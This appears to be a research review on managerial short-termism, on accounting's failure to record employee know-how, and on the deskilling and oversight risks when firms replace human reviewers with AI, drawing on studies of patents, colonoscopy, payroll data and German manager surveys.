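Almeida and colleagues found no fall in productivity at companies with more long-term institutional investors or with easy access to finance. Productivity fell only where the chief executive's pay explicitly depended on earnings per share, as one would expect if short-termism is the cause. The fall was also close to zero at companies with most of their plants in states where unions are weaker. These companies more often closed or sold unproductive plants instead of cutting everywhere.

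### Patents after earnings pressure

*Innovation Under Pressure* (Almeida, Fos and colleagues, 2024) used the same near-miss method to study patents and got the opposite result. Over the following four quarters, companies that would have just missed the forecast produced more patents than the others. Their patents were also more valuable and more widely cited, even though the companies spent less on research. Only companies with a poor record of turning research money into patents cut research spending. The shortage of cash apparently forced managers to drop weak projects.

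So short-term pressure can remove waste. But a year is a short time in research, and some of these patents probably came from work that was already under way. Similarly, a claims department that cuts its training can still have good reviewers a year later, because they were trained before the cut.

INFORMS's *Are Quarterly Earnings Pressures Hurting Companies' Long-Term Innovation Prospects?* (2026) describes a 2026 *Management Science* study in which Corredoira, Goldfarb, Sampson and Shi analysed the patents of thousands of listed US companies from 1997 to 2015. They measured a patent's influence by how often later patents built on it, and its novelty by whether it combined technological concepts in new ways. Companies under stronger short-term pressure produced fewer influential and novel patents. The result held when they looked at changes in institutional ownership and at companies before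 and after mergers or moves between private and public ownership. Private and venture-backed companies did not fully make up for the decline.

Both results can be right. A manager who has to find cash once will probably cut the worst project, but a manager under pressure every year eventually runs out of bad projects and has to cut good ones. If staff cuts work the same way, an insurer may remove people it does not need in the first round, then start losing people it needs in later rounds.

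### Listed and private companies

Private companies have no share price to protect from quarter to quarter, so if the stock market makes managers short-sighted, private companies should invest more than similar listed ones. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found that they do, and that listed companies also respond less to new investment opportunities. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. In a working-paper version reported by the magazine CFO, private companies invested nearly 10 percent of their assets a year, compared with 4 percent for listed companies.

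Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Investment differences between public and private firms*. Using tax returns from a representative sample of all US corporations, they found that listed and private companies invest about equally in physical capital, but that listed companies spend about 50 percent more on research, relative to their assets, than comparable private ones. In an earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), they also followed companies that went public or private. These companies put a larger share of their investment into research after listing and a smaller share after going private. Short-termism predicts the reverse, since cutting research is one of the easiest ways to raise reported profit.

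A listing also makes it easier to raise money. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, a study of the natural gas industry, found that when an opportunity needs a lot of capital, private producers sell the project to a listed company instead of drilling more themselves. Better access to capital could therefore hide any harm from short-term pressure. Listed companies may also do a different kind of research from private ones. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, found that listed companies' patents rely more on existing knowledge and less often enter new fields, and they consider shorter investment horizons a key reason.

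Private companies are probably not free of pressure. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, executives from 46 private companies were about as willing as executives at listed companies to cut discretionary spending or delay a project to meet a target. When the 16 percent project meant missing the target, they put the probability of going ahead at 63 percent, compared with 59 percent at listed companies. Their reasons for meeting targets differed, however. About 70 percent wanted to avoid breaching the terms of their debt, compared with 27 percent at listed companies, and only 39 percent mentioned the share price, compared with 82 percent. Comparing listed and private companies does not settle whether managers give up long-term value to meet short-term targets. But the tax data, which are more representative than the earlier data, make it hard to argue that a stock market listing reduces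 investment overall.

### The cost to the economy

*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) estimates how much short-term pressure costs the US economy. Terry first compared listed companies that just met their profit forecasts with companies that just missed. At the companies that just met their forecasts, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less, and selling, general and administrative costs, which include many office salaries, grew 3.5 points less. Spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ between the two groups. This makes sense because accountants spread the cost of a building over many years, so cancelling one raises this year's profit only a little.

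As Terry points out, this comparison does not measure the effect of meeting a target. Almeida and colleagues grouped companies after removing the effect of buybacks, whereas Terry grouped them by reported profits, and some met the forecast only because they had cut research. The difference between the groups is therefore a sign of manipulation, and Terry uses it to build a model of the whole economy.

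In Terry's model, managers want more research than is good for the owners, because it brings them prestige and a larger company to run. Boards counter this by penalising managers who miss profit targets. The penalties reduce research and make the average company about 1.25 percent more valuable to its owners. But other companies learn from that research, so they benefit less when there is less of it. As a result, the economy grows about 0.05 percentage points less each year, which would leave output about 1 percent lower after 20 years. The welfare loss is equivalent to losing about 1 percent of consumption.

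The managers in this model are not short-termist by the definition used so far, because fully informed owners would choose the same targets. The loss is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the firm. More patient shareholders would keep the targets, so the obvious remedy would be a subsidy for research. This conclusion depends on managers overspending when they have no targets. If Stein is right that managers sacrifice future profits to support the share price, the owners lose as well.

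Other estimates are less stable. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023) modelled companies that raise prices to meet profit targets and lose customers later as a result. They calculated that this reduces consumers' welfare by 4 percent. In a later draft, Errico and colleagues found that consumers gain 1.2 percent, because higher incomes outweigh the higher prices. Since this estimate changed from a loss to a gain between drafts, no single figure for the whole economy deserves much confidence.

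The evidence that managers respond to short-term pressure is much stronger. Companies invest less when the chief executive's shares vest, and manufacturers with a reason to buy back shares become less productive. These effects matter to the companies concerned, but in any one quarter most companies are more than a cent away from their forecast. If Terry's figure is roughly right, the total cost also builds up slowly enough to fit the decades of rising profits that Kaplan cites.

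### Whether the findings carry over to AI

Replacing people with AI could be a much cheaper way to reach a target than buying back shares. Suppose the insurer earns 100 million a year and has 50 million shares worth 30 each, so it earns 50 cents per share each quarter. To raise that by one cent, it would have to buy back about 2 percent of its shares for about 30 million. Replacing the reviewers saves 10 million a year, which adds 5 cents per share every quarter before tax. If managers pay for buybacks to gain a cent, some of them should find replacing people with AI very tempting.

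An insurer's manager can't replace human reviewers with AI in the last week of a quarter to meet that quarter's target. The insurer has to install and test the system, and may owe the reviewers severance pay, so results could look worse in the first quarter. A yearly target or a vesting date that the manager has known about for years is therefore more likely to lead to replacement than a late discovery that the firm will narrowly miss a quarterly target.

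The loss from replacing human judgment with AI is also harder for investors to see than the loss from cutting research. Investors can see when a company spends less on research, but an insurer that replaces its reviewers with AI still settles as many claims as before, at a lower cost. If Stein is right that managers first cut what investors cannot see, they should be more tempted to replace human judgment with AI than to cut research, and the studies of research spending may understate the risk.

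Other findings suggest that short-term pressure could slow AI adoption. The near-miss firms in the buyback study bought fewer computers and machines, and a company short of cash might also put off an expensive AI project. Nuri Ersahin, who co-wrote the study, thinks the implications for AI investment could be even more significant, according to SMU's *The Cost of Being Short Term*. These manufacturers cut both technology and skilled staff. This partly fits the idea that short horizons steer firms away from costly redesign and towards quick savings, but the factories did not replace the lost staff with machines. An AI system rented by the month also needs much less cash up front than new machinery, so firms under pressure may treat it differently.

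Vesting dates would allow a direct test. Researchers would need to know when each company handed a type of decision to AI and what happened to the employees who used to make it. They could then check whether companies replace more people in the quarters before a large part of the chief executive's equity vests. If so, they could compare those replacements with ones the same companies made at other times. If short-termism is the cause, the replacements made before vesting should turn out worse, with more claim decisions overturned on appeal and more reviewers hired back.

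The second step is essential because, as the patent results show, pressure can also lead managers to make cuts that were overdue. It will also take longer, because in the insurer's case the losses do not begin until year 3, and few companies have trusted AI with such decisions for that long. A study in 2026 could test whether pressure speeds up replacement, but would probably come too early to measure what the owners lose.

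## Do a firm's accounts show what it loses?

The insurer's accounts show the wages it saved and almost nothing about what its employees know. An owner would probably look there first to find out whether the insurer had given up something valuable. If the accounts recorded employees' knowledge, investors could see a manager running it down to meet a target, and Stein's managers would have less to gain from doing so.

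### Why know-how is missing from the balance sheet

Most countries outside the United States use the rules of the International Accounting Standards Board. Its *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004) defines an asset as a resource that a firm controls and expects to benefit from. A firm controls a resource if it can get the benefits and keep others from getting them. It can do this with a patent, but usually not with a skilled team, because the team's members can resign. Legal protection, such as an employee's duty of confidentiality, can sometimes give the firm enough control. But a duty of confidentiality covers only secrets, so it doesn't give the firm control over a reviewer's ability to sense that a repair estimate is too high.

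Training is therefore an expense in the year it takes place. In 2020, the committee that interprets the IASB's rules considered a company that supplied outsourced services and had to train its staff on a customer's equipment. The contract let the company charge the customer for the training, but the committee still concluded that the company had to book the cost as an expense immediately, because the trained staff could leave.

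A firm that develops its own software must record the cost as an asset if it can show, among other things, that it can finish the software, that the software will be useful and that it can measure the spending reliably. It then spreads the cost, which includes the pay of employees who work on the software, over the years of use. An insurer may therefore be able to record a claims reviewer's pay as an asset for a month spent helping to build a claims system, but the reviewer's pay for a month spent teaching a junior to judge claims is an expense.

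This advantage for AI is limited, because many firms rent AI over the internet. In a 2019 decision, the same committee treated access to software on a supplier's machines as a service, so firms record the fees as an expense, as they do wages. The cost of adapting such software is often an expense too, as is the cost of reorganising a department. This is one reason redesigning claims handling around AI lowers profit at first.

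US rules come closest to valuing a workforce when one company buys another, because the buyer must value what it has bought, including things the seller never recorded. Deloitte's *4.10 Intangible Assets* explains that the buyer lists patents and customer lists separately but includes the staff in goodwill, the part of the price that it cannot assign to anything identifiable. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US rules, reasoned that employees have no contract as a group and that nobody could sell the group without disrupting the business. Even the value a buyer puts on the workforce covers only having people in place to keep the business running, and excludes their specialised knowledge.

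If a company buys another and later dismisses the acquired employees, the goodwill from the purchase stays on its balance sheet unless the value of the whole business unit falls below its recorded amount. A smaller wage bill raises the unit's expected profit, so the dismissals at first make a write-down less likely.

Accountants could put a monetary value on a workforce if they had to. Deloitte notes that when a company buys a group of assets too limited to count as a business, it records the acquired workforce separately.

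### How replacing a team adds 11 cents a share

Suppose the insurer also employs 100 underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price. They cost 10 million a year, and an AI system that could replace them costs 3 million. Severance pay comes to 4 million. The insurer has 50 million shares and pays 21 percent tax. Over the years, it has spent 6 million on training these underwriters. Compared with keeping them, its accounts change as follows:

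| Millions, except per share | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| AI fees | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Severance | −4.0 | 0 |
| Know-how that cost 6 million | no entry | no entry |
| Profit before tax | +3.0 | +7.0 |
| Profit after tax | +2.4 | +5.5 |
| Earnings per share | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Adjusted earnings per share | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Companies publish adjusted earnings alongside their official profit, leaving out costs they regard as one-off, which commonly include severance. If analysts follow the adjusted figure, the insurer gets the full 11 cents in the first year, and the cost of the dismissals appears only in the official accounts.

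The accounts show no loss of the 6 million because the insurer already booked it as an expense when it trained the underwriters. If the insurer had instead spent the money on software meant to last six years and scrapped it after two, it would have to write off the remaining 4 million, which would lower that year's earnings by about 6 cents a share.

The 6 million did reduce the insurer's profit while it was building the know-how, but the accounts record no expense as that know-how is used up. They therefore understate a firm's profitability while it trains people and overstate it while the firm uses up what they learned. The 6 million is also only what the know-how cost. The know-how may now be worth nothing to the insurer if AI can do the work just as well, or far more than 6 million if the underwriters were unusually good.

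How much this matters depends on how investors value the 11 cents. In the earlier example, the insurer's shares trade at 30 and earn 2 a year, so investors pay 15 times earnings. If they expect the saving to last, it adds about 83 million to the company's value. If they know it will last only two years, it is worth about 10 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. Ma's finding that shares barely react to AI layoffs on average suggests that investors don't simply assume such savings will last. But the accounts do little to help them tell a lasting saving from a temporary one.

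### Where the later costs turn up

Accountants record most of the damage when it finally costs money, but they record it by type of cost and by year, and no line in the accounts connects it with the decision to replace the team.

| Later cost | Where accountants book it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly priced policies | Claims paid, over several years | Weather, repair prices |
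| Correcting the AI's mistakes | Wages of the remaining staff | More business, pay rises |
| Outside experts | Professional fees | An unusual lawsuit |
| Hiring underwriters again | Recruitment costs and wages | Normal staff turnover |
| Customers who leave | Nowhere, except as lower revenue | Rivals' prices |

The savings from replacing human judgment with AI may also appear in one manager's accounts and the losses in another's. For example, an insurer's head of underwriting may report lower wage costs while the claims department pays for badly priced policies.

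Even someone who suspected the connection would find it hard to prove from yearly totals. Suppose bad pricing costs the insurer 8 million a year, more than the 7 million it saves, and its claims normally vary by about 10 million from one year to the next (one standard deviation). The average of $n$ years then has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{n}$ million. For 8 million to be more than twice that, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, $n$ has to be above 6.25, so detecting the loss would take more than six years, and the manager may well have left by then.

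The firm can do much better because it can compare individual policies. It could have people price a random tenth of new policies and see whether those lose less money on average than the ones the AI priced. An outside shareholder can't run this test, and a manager who looks only two years ahead has little reason to.

### How a simulated team's accounts compare with what it loses

In *The Capability Transfer*, the October 2026 version of a working paper, Catrinescu estimates how large the visible and invisible parts might be. The estimates come from a simulation of a firm with senior and junior staff, partly calibrated to published experiments. For a team that had ten seniors and about fourteen juniors in 2022, the baseline gives these results for 2035:

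| | Result for 2035 | Visible in the accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on wages, after AI fees | €367,000 a year (21%) | Yes, at once |
| Work that nobody can do properly | €26,000 a year (1.5% of tasks) | Partly, and only from 2032 |
| Senior capacity for work AI doesn't cover | 41% lower than in 2022 | No |
| Time to turn an average junior into a senior | 9.0 years, up from 4.9 | No |

Catrinescu concludes that the saving from replacing human judgment with AI is immediate and visible, the measurable cost comes later and is only 7 percent of the saving, and most of the loss never appears in any output account. In this model, a manager can be right about every figure the firm reports and still reduce the firm's ability to handle new problems.

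However, the 41 percent decline combines a fall of about a third in the number of seniors with a fall from 50 to 43 percent in the share of tasks that AI doesn't cover. The second fall isn't a loss, because the firm needs fewer seniors when AI covers more of the work. In 2035, the simulated team still has about 94 percent of the seniors it needs.

The missing capacity does more harm if the work changes. Catrinescu simulates a shock in 2040, such as new regulations, that returns a quarter of the firm's tasks to human judgment. In 2052, 16 percent of the firm's tasks remain undone or badly done, compared with about 9 percent in 2050 without the shock. A firm that had kept recording its seniors' corrections, so that its AI could learn from them, recovers to 5 percent.

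In one alternative run, the manager has a longer horizon, discounting at 10 percent instead of looking three years ahead. The firm then saves 17 percent of its wage bill by 2035 rather than 21 percent, and leaves 0.8 percent of tasks undone rather than 1.5 percent. By 2050, it leaves 5.7 percent undone rather than 9.1 percent. So in this model, a longer horizon prevents just under half of the measurable loss in 2035 and a little over a third of it in 2050, and the rest occurs even under a patient manager.

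The model also doesn't show that the owners lose overall. In every scenario for which Catrinescu sets out a full account, the saving in the year shown is larger than the measurable cost, even in the most extreme scenario, where a quarter of the tasks go undone by 2050. The measurable cost is a lower bound, because Catrinescu values difficult work at the average cost of a task. Whether the unmeasured loss is large enough to reverse the result depends on how likely a shock is, which the model doesn't estimate.

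The numbers also depend on assumptions. Catrinescu assumes that 40 percent of the work requiring tacit knowledge is specific to the firm, but knows of no measurement of this share. If the share is 10 percent, no tasks go undone in 2035, and if it is 80 percent, almost 8 percent of tasks do. The direction of the bias in the accounts is more reliable than its size, because the direction follows from accounting rules that apply to every firm.

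The cost of preventing the loss also appears in the accounts. In another run, the firm has juniors do a fifth of the difficult work without AI, which keeps the number of seniors close to what the firm needs until 2050. By 2035, this costs the team roughly €110,000 a year more than the baseline in wages and poorer work. A manager who protects the firm's skill therefore has to report a cost every year but has no figure for the loss avoided.

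### What companies have to disclose about their staff

Companies could report on their workforce outside the balance sheet. Since 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to state how many people they employ and to describe their human capital, including any measures they focus on in running the business, such as those for developing and keeping staff. They must do so only as far as the information is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule doesn't prescribe any measure of skill, so an insurer that doesn't track whether its reviewers can still judge a claim has no such measure to report.

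The human capital rule may not last. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists it among the areas the SEC could consider cutting back. The SEC's chair has ordered a review of all of Regulation S-K, the rulebook that contains it, because burying shareholders in immaterial information does not protect them, according to his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026). Some respondents want companies to be free to leave out anything immaterial, even where a specific rule calls for it, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*. That would make little difference to the human capital rule, which already covers only material information.

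The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, proposed in November 2026, would not change the human capital rule, but it would affect what investors know about managers' time horizons. It would focus pay disclosure on the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Current rules generally also cover the three next-highest-paid executives. If one of those three decides to replace the underwriters, shareholders would find it harder to learn whether that executive's bonus depends on one year's results or five.

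A US accounting standard from 2024 will require public companies to show how much of each main expense line is employee pay, and generally to list one-time severance separately, according to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*. The standard applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so most companies will first publish these figures in early 2028.

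An investor will then be able to see pay fall in the insurer's underwriting costs and severance rise in the same year. But the figures cover only a company's own employees, so pay would fall in the same way whether the insurer replaced its underwriters with AI or with an outsourcing firm. Pay can also move to another line. Deloitte explains that when employees build software that the company records as an asset, their pay later appears as amortisation, the yearly share of the asset's cost. Investors also won't be able to tell from the accounts whether the remaining underwriters can still price a risk without help.

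European rules require more disclosure about staff. Under the EU's 2023 sustainability reporting standards, large companies must report how many employees left, the turnover rate and the average hours of training, where these are material. But in December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue. That month, EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards, proposed dropping more than half of the mandatory data points. Hours of training are a poor measure of judgment, since hours spent on a course about using the AI count the same as hours spent reviewing claims without it.

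### Whether firms should put a value on their staff

There are good reasons to keep know-how off the balance sheet. The IASB notes that in some cases a firm can't separate the cost of creating something intangible from the cost of its daily operations. An underwriter learns mostly by pricing policies, so a manager could describe almost any part of the wage bill as training. If the insurer could record 6 million of wages as an asset and write it off evenly over six years, it would report 5 million more profit in the first year, which would give the managers in Stein's model another way to bring profit forward.

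Writing the asset off might not deter them either, because a company that leaves severance out of its adjusted earnings would probably leave out a write-off of know-how too.

Investors can also look at staff turnover, job advertisements, employees' reviews of the company and, for an insurer, complaints and overturned claim decisions. If these signals are good enough, a formal valuation adds cost but little information.

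Staff turnover is a weak signal of what the insurer loses. It jumps when the insurer dismisses its underwriters and can then fall below its old level, because the people most likely to leave have already gone. It also doesn't show whether the employees who stay are losing practice. Complaints are more useful for detecting wrongly rejected claims, but they don't reveal underpriced policies, because customers don't complain about a low price.

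A better approach is to measure what employees can do and report it without turning it into money. Catrinescu proposes three such measures: how much unaided practice juniors get on work the AI can't do, how much senior time goes into such work, and how long the firm would need to rebuild an expert. The model calculates this rebuild time, in years, as

$$T = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln\frac{\bar S - S_L}{\bar S - S_{\min}}$$

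where $\bar S$ is full skill, $S_L$ the juniors' average skill, $S_{\min}$ the skill a senior needs and $\kappa$ the speed of learning. With $\bar S$ = 1, $S_{\min}$ = 0.9 and $\kappa$ = 0.2, a fall in the juniors' skill from 0.73 to 0.39 raises the rebuild time from about five years to nine. The formula assumes that juniors then practise without AI, and a real firm would first have to estimate how fast its people learn.

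The share of cases that staff can handle unaided is easier to measure. Once a year, the insurer could have its remaining reviewers decide 200 randomly chosen closed claims without AI. If they get 90 percent right in one year and 78 percent two years later, the difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The insurer would detect the decline within two years, long before it could do so from its yearly claims totals.

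Managers could still manipulate such a test by choosing easy claims or letting reviewers rehearse, so an auditor should draw the sample. A poor score would show owners that the insurer had become more dependent on its AI. It would not prove that replacement was a mistake, because the insurer may never need the skill again. A board could ask for the test without waiting for accounting rules to change.

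## How much knowledge and oversight capacity is lost, and how fast?

Without such a test, nobody can say how much skill a particular firm has lost. The best measurements come from other settings, such as small German firms where an employee died and hospitals where doctors went back to working without AI. They suggest a firm loses know-how fastest when experienced people leave. The evidence that people lose skill while they stay in the job is more mixed, and a shortage of new experts would take many years to develop.

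### Knowledge that leaves with people

An insurer would lose little when a claims reviewer left if any trained person could take over the job. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) used German social security records to test how easily firms replace people. They compared about 34,000 small firms in which a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms that had no death that year. They studied deaths because resignations and dismissals often have to do with how the firm is doing, and they left out workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years.

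After an employee died, the firms hired only 0.4 extra people on average in the first year, and pay for the remaining full-time staff rose by about 0.6 percent. This suggests that good replacements were hard to find, because otherwise each firm would have hired one and nothing would have changed for the other employees. The pay rise was largest for people in the same kind of job, whom the firm now needed more. When a manager or specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, which suggests that their work had depended on that person.

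Jäger and colleagues then used a model of wage setting to estimate how much replacing a worker must cost to explain these changes in pay. Their estimates range from 65 to 278 percent of a year's salary, whereas surveys of hiring and training costs usually suggest about a month's pay. For a reviewer who earns $90,000, their range is $58,500 to about $250,000. The changes in pay and hiring are well measured, but the replacement cost depends on the model, and the researchers had no suitable data on revenue or productivity.

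An insurer that dismisses a whole team could lose more per person. The firms in the study had about 14 employees on average, and when one died, the others could fill in. The estimates also imply that each additional hire costs more than the last. But an insurer can plan a handover, which isn't possible with a sudden death, and it pays to replace the reviewers only if it needs them again.

In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) measured how fast Lockheed lost know-how, using its records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first, mainly because the workers had become better at their tasks. Lockheed then cut production because demand fell. When production picked up again, each plane took more hours than before the cut.

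In simplified form, Benkard explains this with two equations:

$$H = A\,E^{-0.63} \qquad\qquad E_{t+1} = 0.96\,E_t + q_t$$

Here $H$ is the labour a plane requires, $A$ is a constant, $E$ is the firm's experience and $q_t$ is the number of planes it finishes in month $t$. Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, so 61 percent was left after a year. If it had built nothing in that year, the next plane would have taken about 36 percent more labour. Only about 70 percent of the experience carried over to a shorter version of the same plane, built in the same plants.

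Benkard tested other explanations, including a strike and the price of materials, and none fitted as well. But the data can't show how much of the loss came from people leaving and how much from people forgetting. Aircraft makers often could not rehire workers they had laid off, and under the union contract, filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

To illustrate their model, Caosun and Aral assumed a $\kappa$ of 0.3, at which someone who left everything to AI would still have 74 percent of their skill after a year. Lockheed's forgetting was faster, corresponding to a $\kappa$ of about 0.49. Nobody has measured $\kappa$ for claims reviewers. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented this kind of forgetting only in aircraft production, shipbuilding and service franchises, all of which need a lot of labour and have high staff turnover.

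### Skill that fades in people who stay

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on whether experienced people lose skill when they work with AI, because hospitals record how often each doctor finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

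Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Catrinescu adds that three months is too short for doctors to learn about cancers they have missed. Learning about them might have made the doctors more careful again, in which case the drop reflects a habit more than a lost skill.

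Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
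|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors were about as skilled as when they started and had not learned from the AI.

The Norwegian trial weakens the case for rapid deskilling but doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval still allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. AI also didn't improve these doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. They also knew they were in a study, which may have kept them alert. Beginners may even benefit from training with AI. In a small study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with AI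 performed better in later examinations.

The losses are clearer among people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers who used AI while learning a new software library. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code on their own.

How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. Catrinescu describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to AI did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose version of the same AI withheld solutions and prompted them to work the problem out did 127 percent better in practice than students without AI, and no worse in the exam.

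These studies are short compared with a career. The student experiment covered a single course, and the Norwegian doctors each did at most a few hundred examinations with AI. The five- and ten-year losses in Caosun and Aral's model are therefore still inferences, and so is the assumption that claims reviewers' judgment declines the way doctors' ability to spot polyps does.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

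A firm could keep its experts in practice and still run short of them later because nobody is learning the job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in the payroll records of several million US employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25 year olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Had it grown as fast in the exposed occupations as in the rest, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 in 2022, instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier.

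Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people in jobs exposed to AI are not leaving or losing them more often than others, so the shortfall comes from reduced hiring. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, as one would expect if firms were using AI in place of junior workers.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. When they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, shrinks from about 18 to 9 percent, and the smaller figure is only marginally significant. It would be more accurate if the pandemic harmed graduates' education, as it may have. Or AI may be particularly good at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

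The timing is also disputed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It also cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who found that, within highly exposed occupations, job ads for junior and senior roles fell at similar rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and had only returned to their earlier level by November 2022. The gap has since widened by about 17 more points, which the end of a boom can't explain.

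Studies of individual firms give more direct evidence about firms' decisions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. However, firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

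The payroll sample may overstate the national pattern. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percent in that sample but about 2 percent in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. The payroll data therefore measure the decline in young people's employment well for the firms in the sample, but not how much of that decline AI caused.

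Even if AI caused the entire decline, the number of experts would fall slowly. Suppose insurers trained 19 percent fewer reviewers from now on, and each reviewer worked for 40 years. The total number of reviewers would shrink by about half a percent a year. It would fall much sooner at an insurer whose reviewers are mostly close to retirement.

This calculation assumes that juniors learn as much as they used to. But according to Brookings, a memo that a junior analyst writes with a lot of help from AI looks just like one written unaided, even though the analyst has missed the practice. Employment figures do not measure this lost practice.

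### What German managers plan to do

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026 about their hiring plans. Among managers whose firms needed entry-level staff, about 31 percent expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, and 5.5 percent expected AI to increase it. For experienced staff, 25 percent expected a reduction and 10 percent an increase. Most expected no effect on either group. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced people because someone has to supervise the AI, but the answers did not support this.

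The survey also included an experiment in which Rost and Stephany asked every manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They randomly told some managers that the work was standardised, such as maintaining data, and others that it required professional judgment. The managers rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point lower for work that required judgment.

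So managers do distinguish between standardised work and work that needs judgment, which counts against the fear that firms will hand over judgment indiscriminately. But juniors have usually started with standardised work and learned judgment by doing it. A firm that gives only the standardised work to AI may still end up with nobody ready to do the work that needs judgment.

Among firms whose revenue had just fallen and was expected to fall again, 42 percent thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 percent of firms with mixed or stable revenue. Pressure on this year's results may make replacement more attractive, as the theory of short-termism predicts. But firms in decline have other reasons to hire fewer people, and managers may find it hard to separate those from the effect of AI. The answers also describe intentions rather than actual hiring.

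Some firms plan to hire more junior staff. IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff, according to Catrinescu. It also changed the jobs to involve less coding and more contact with customers.

### Whether human checking is worth keeping

In the German survey, managers rated the importance of human review of AI output at 4.3 out of 5, even for standardised work. But more of them expected to cut hiring of experienced people than to increase it. If reviewers learn to recognise bad decisions mainly by having made similar decisions themselves, firms that make these cuts will find it harder to get the review these managers want.

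It is well established that people often miss AI's mistakes. Brookings describes an experiment in which consultants used AI on a task it could not solve. They followed its confident wrong answers and did about 19 percentage points worse. It is less certain that practice without AI would have protected them. The studies of doctors and programmers mostly measure how well people work alone, and a person could get worse at that and still be able to spot an AI's mistakes. The loss of oversight capacity is therefore mostly inferred from the loss of skill.

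People may also stop checking AI advice while they still have the skill to do so. Catrinescu reports five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), who gave people AI advice that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 35 percent of the time without AI, but only 1 percent of the time when the advice appeared automatically. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but still much less careful than people without AI. Real AI advice is usually right, and nobody knows whether people would defer as much in an experiment that reflected this.

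There is a good argument that firms should not try to preserve human checking at all. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analyzed many experiments together and found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger one. Singh and colleagues cite this work and several later studies with similar findings. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes too expensive to motivate people to stay vigilant, because there are so few errors to find.

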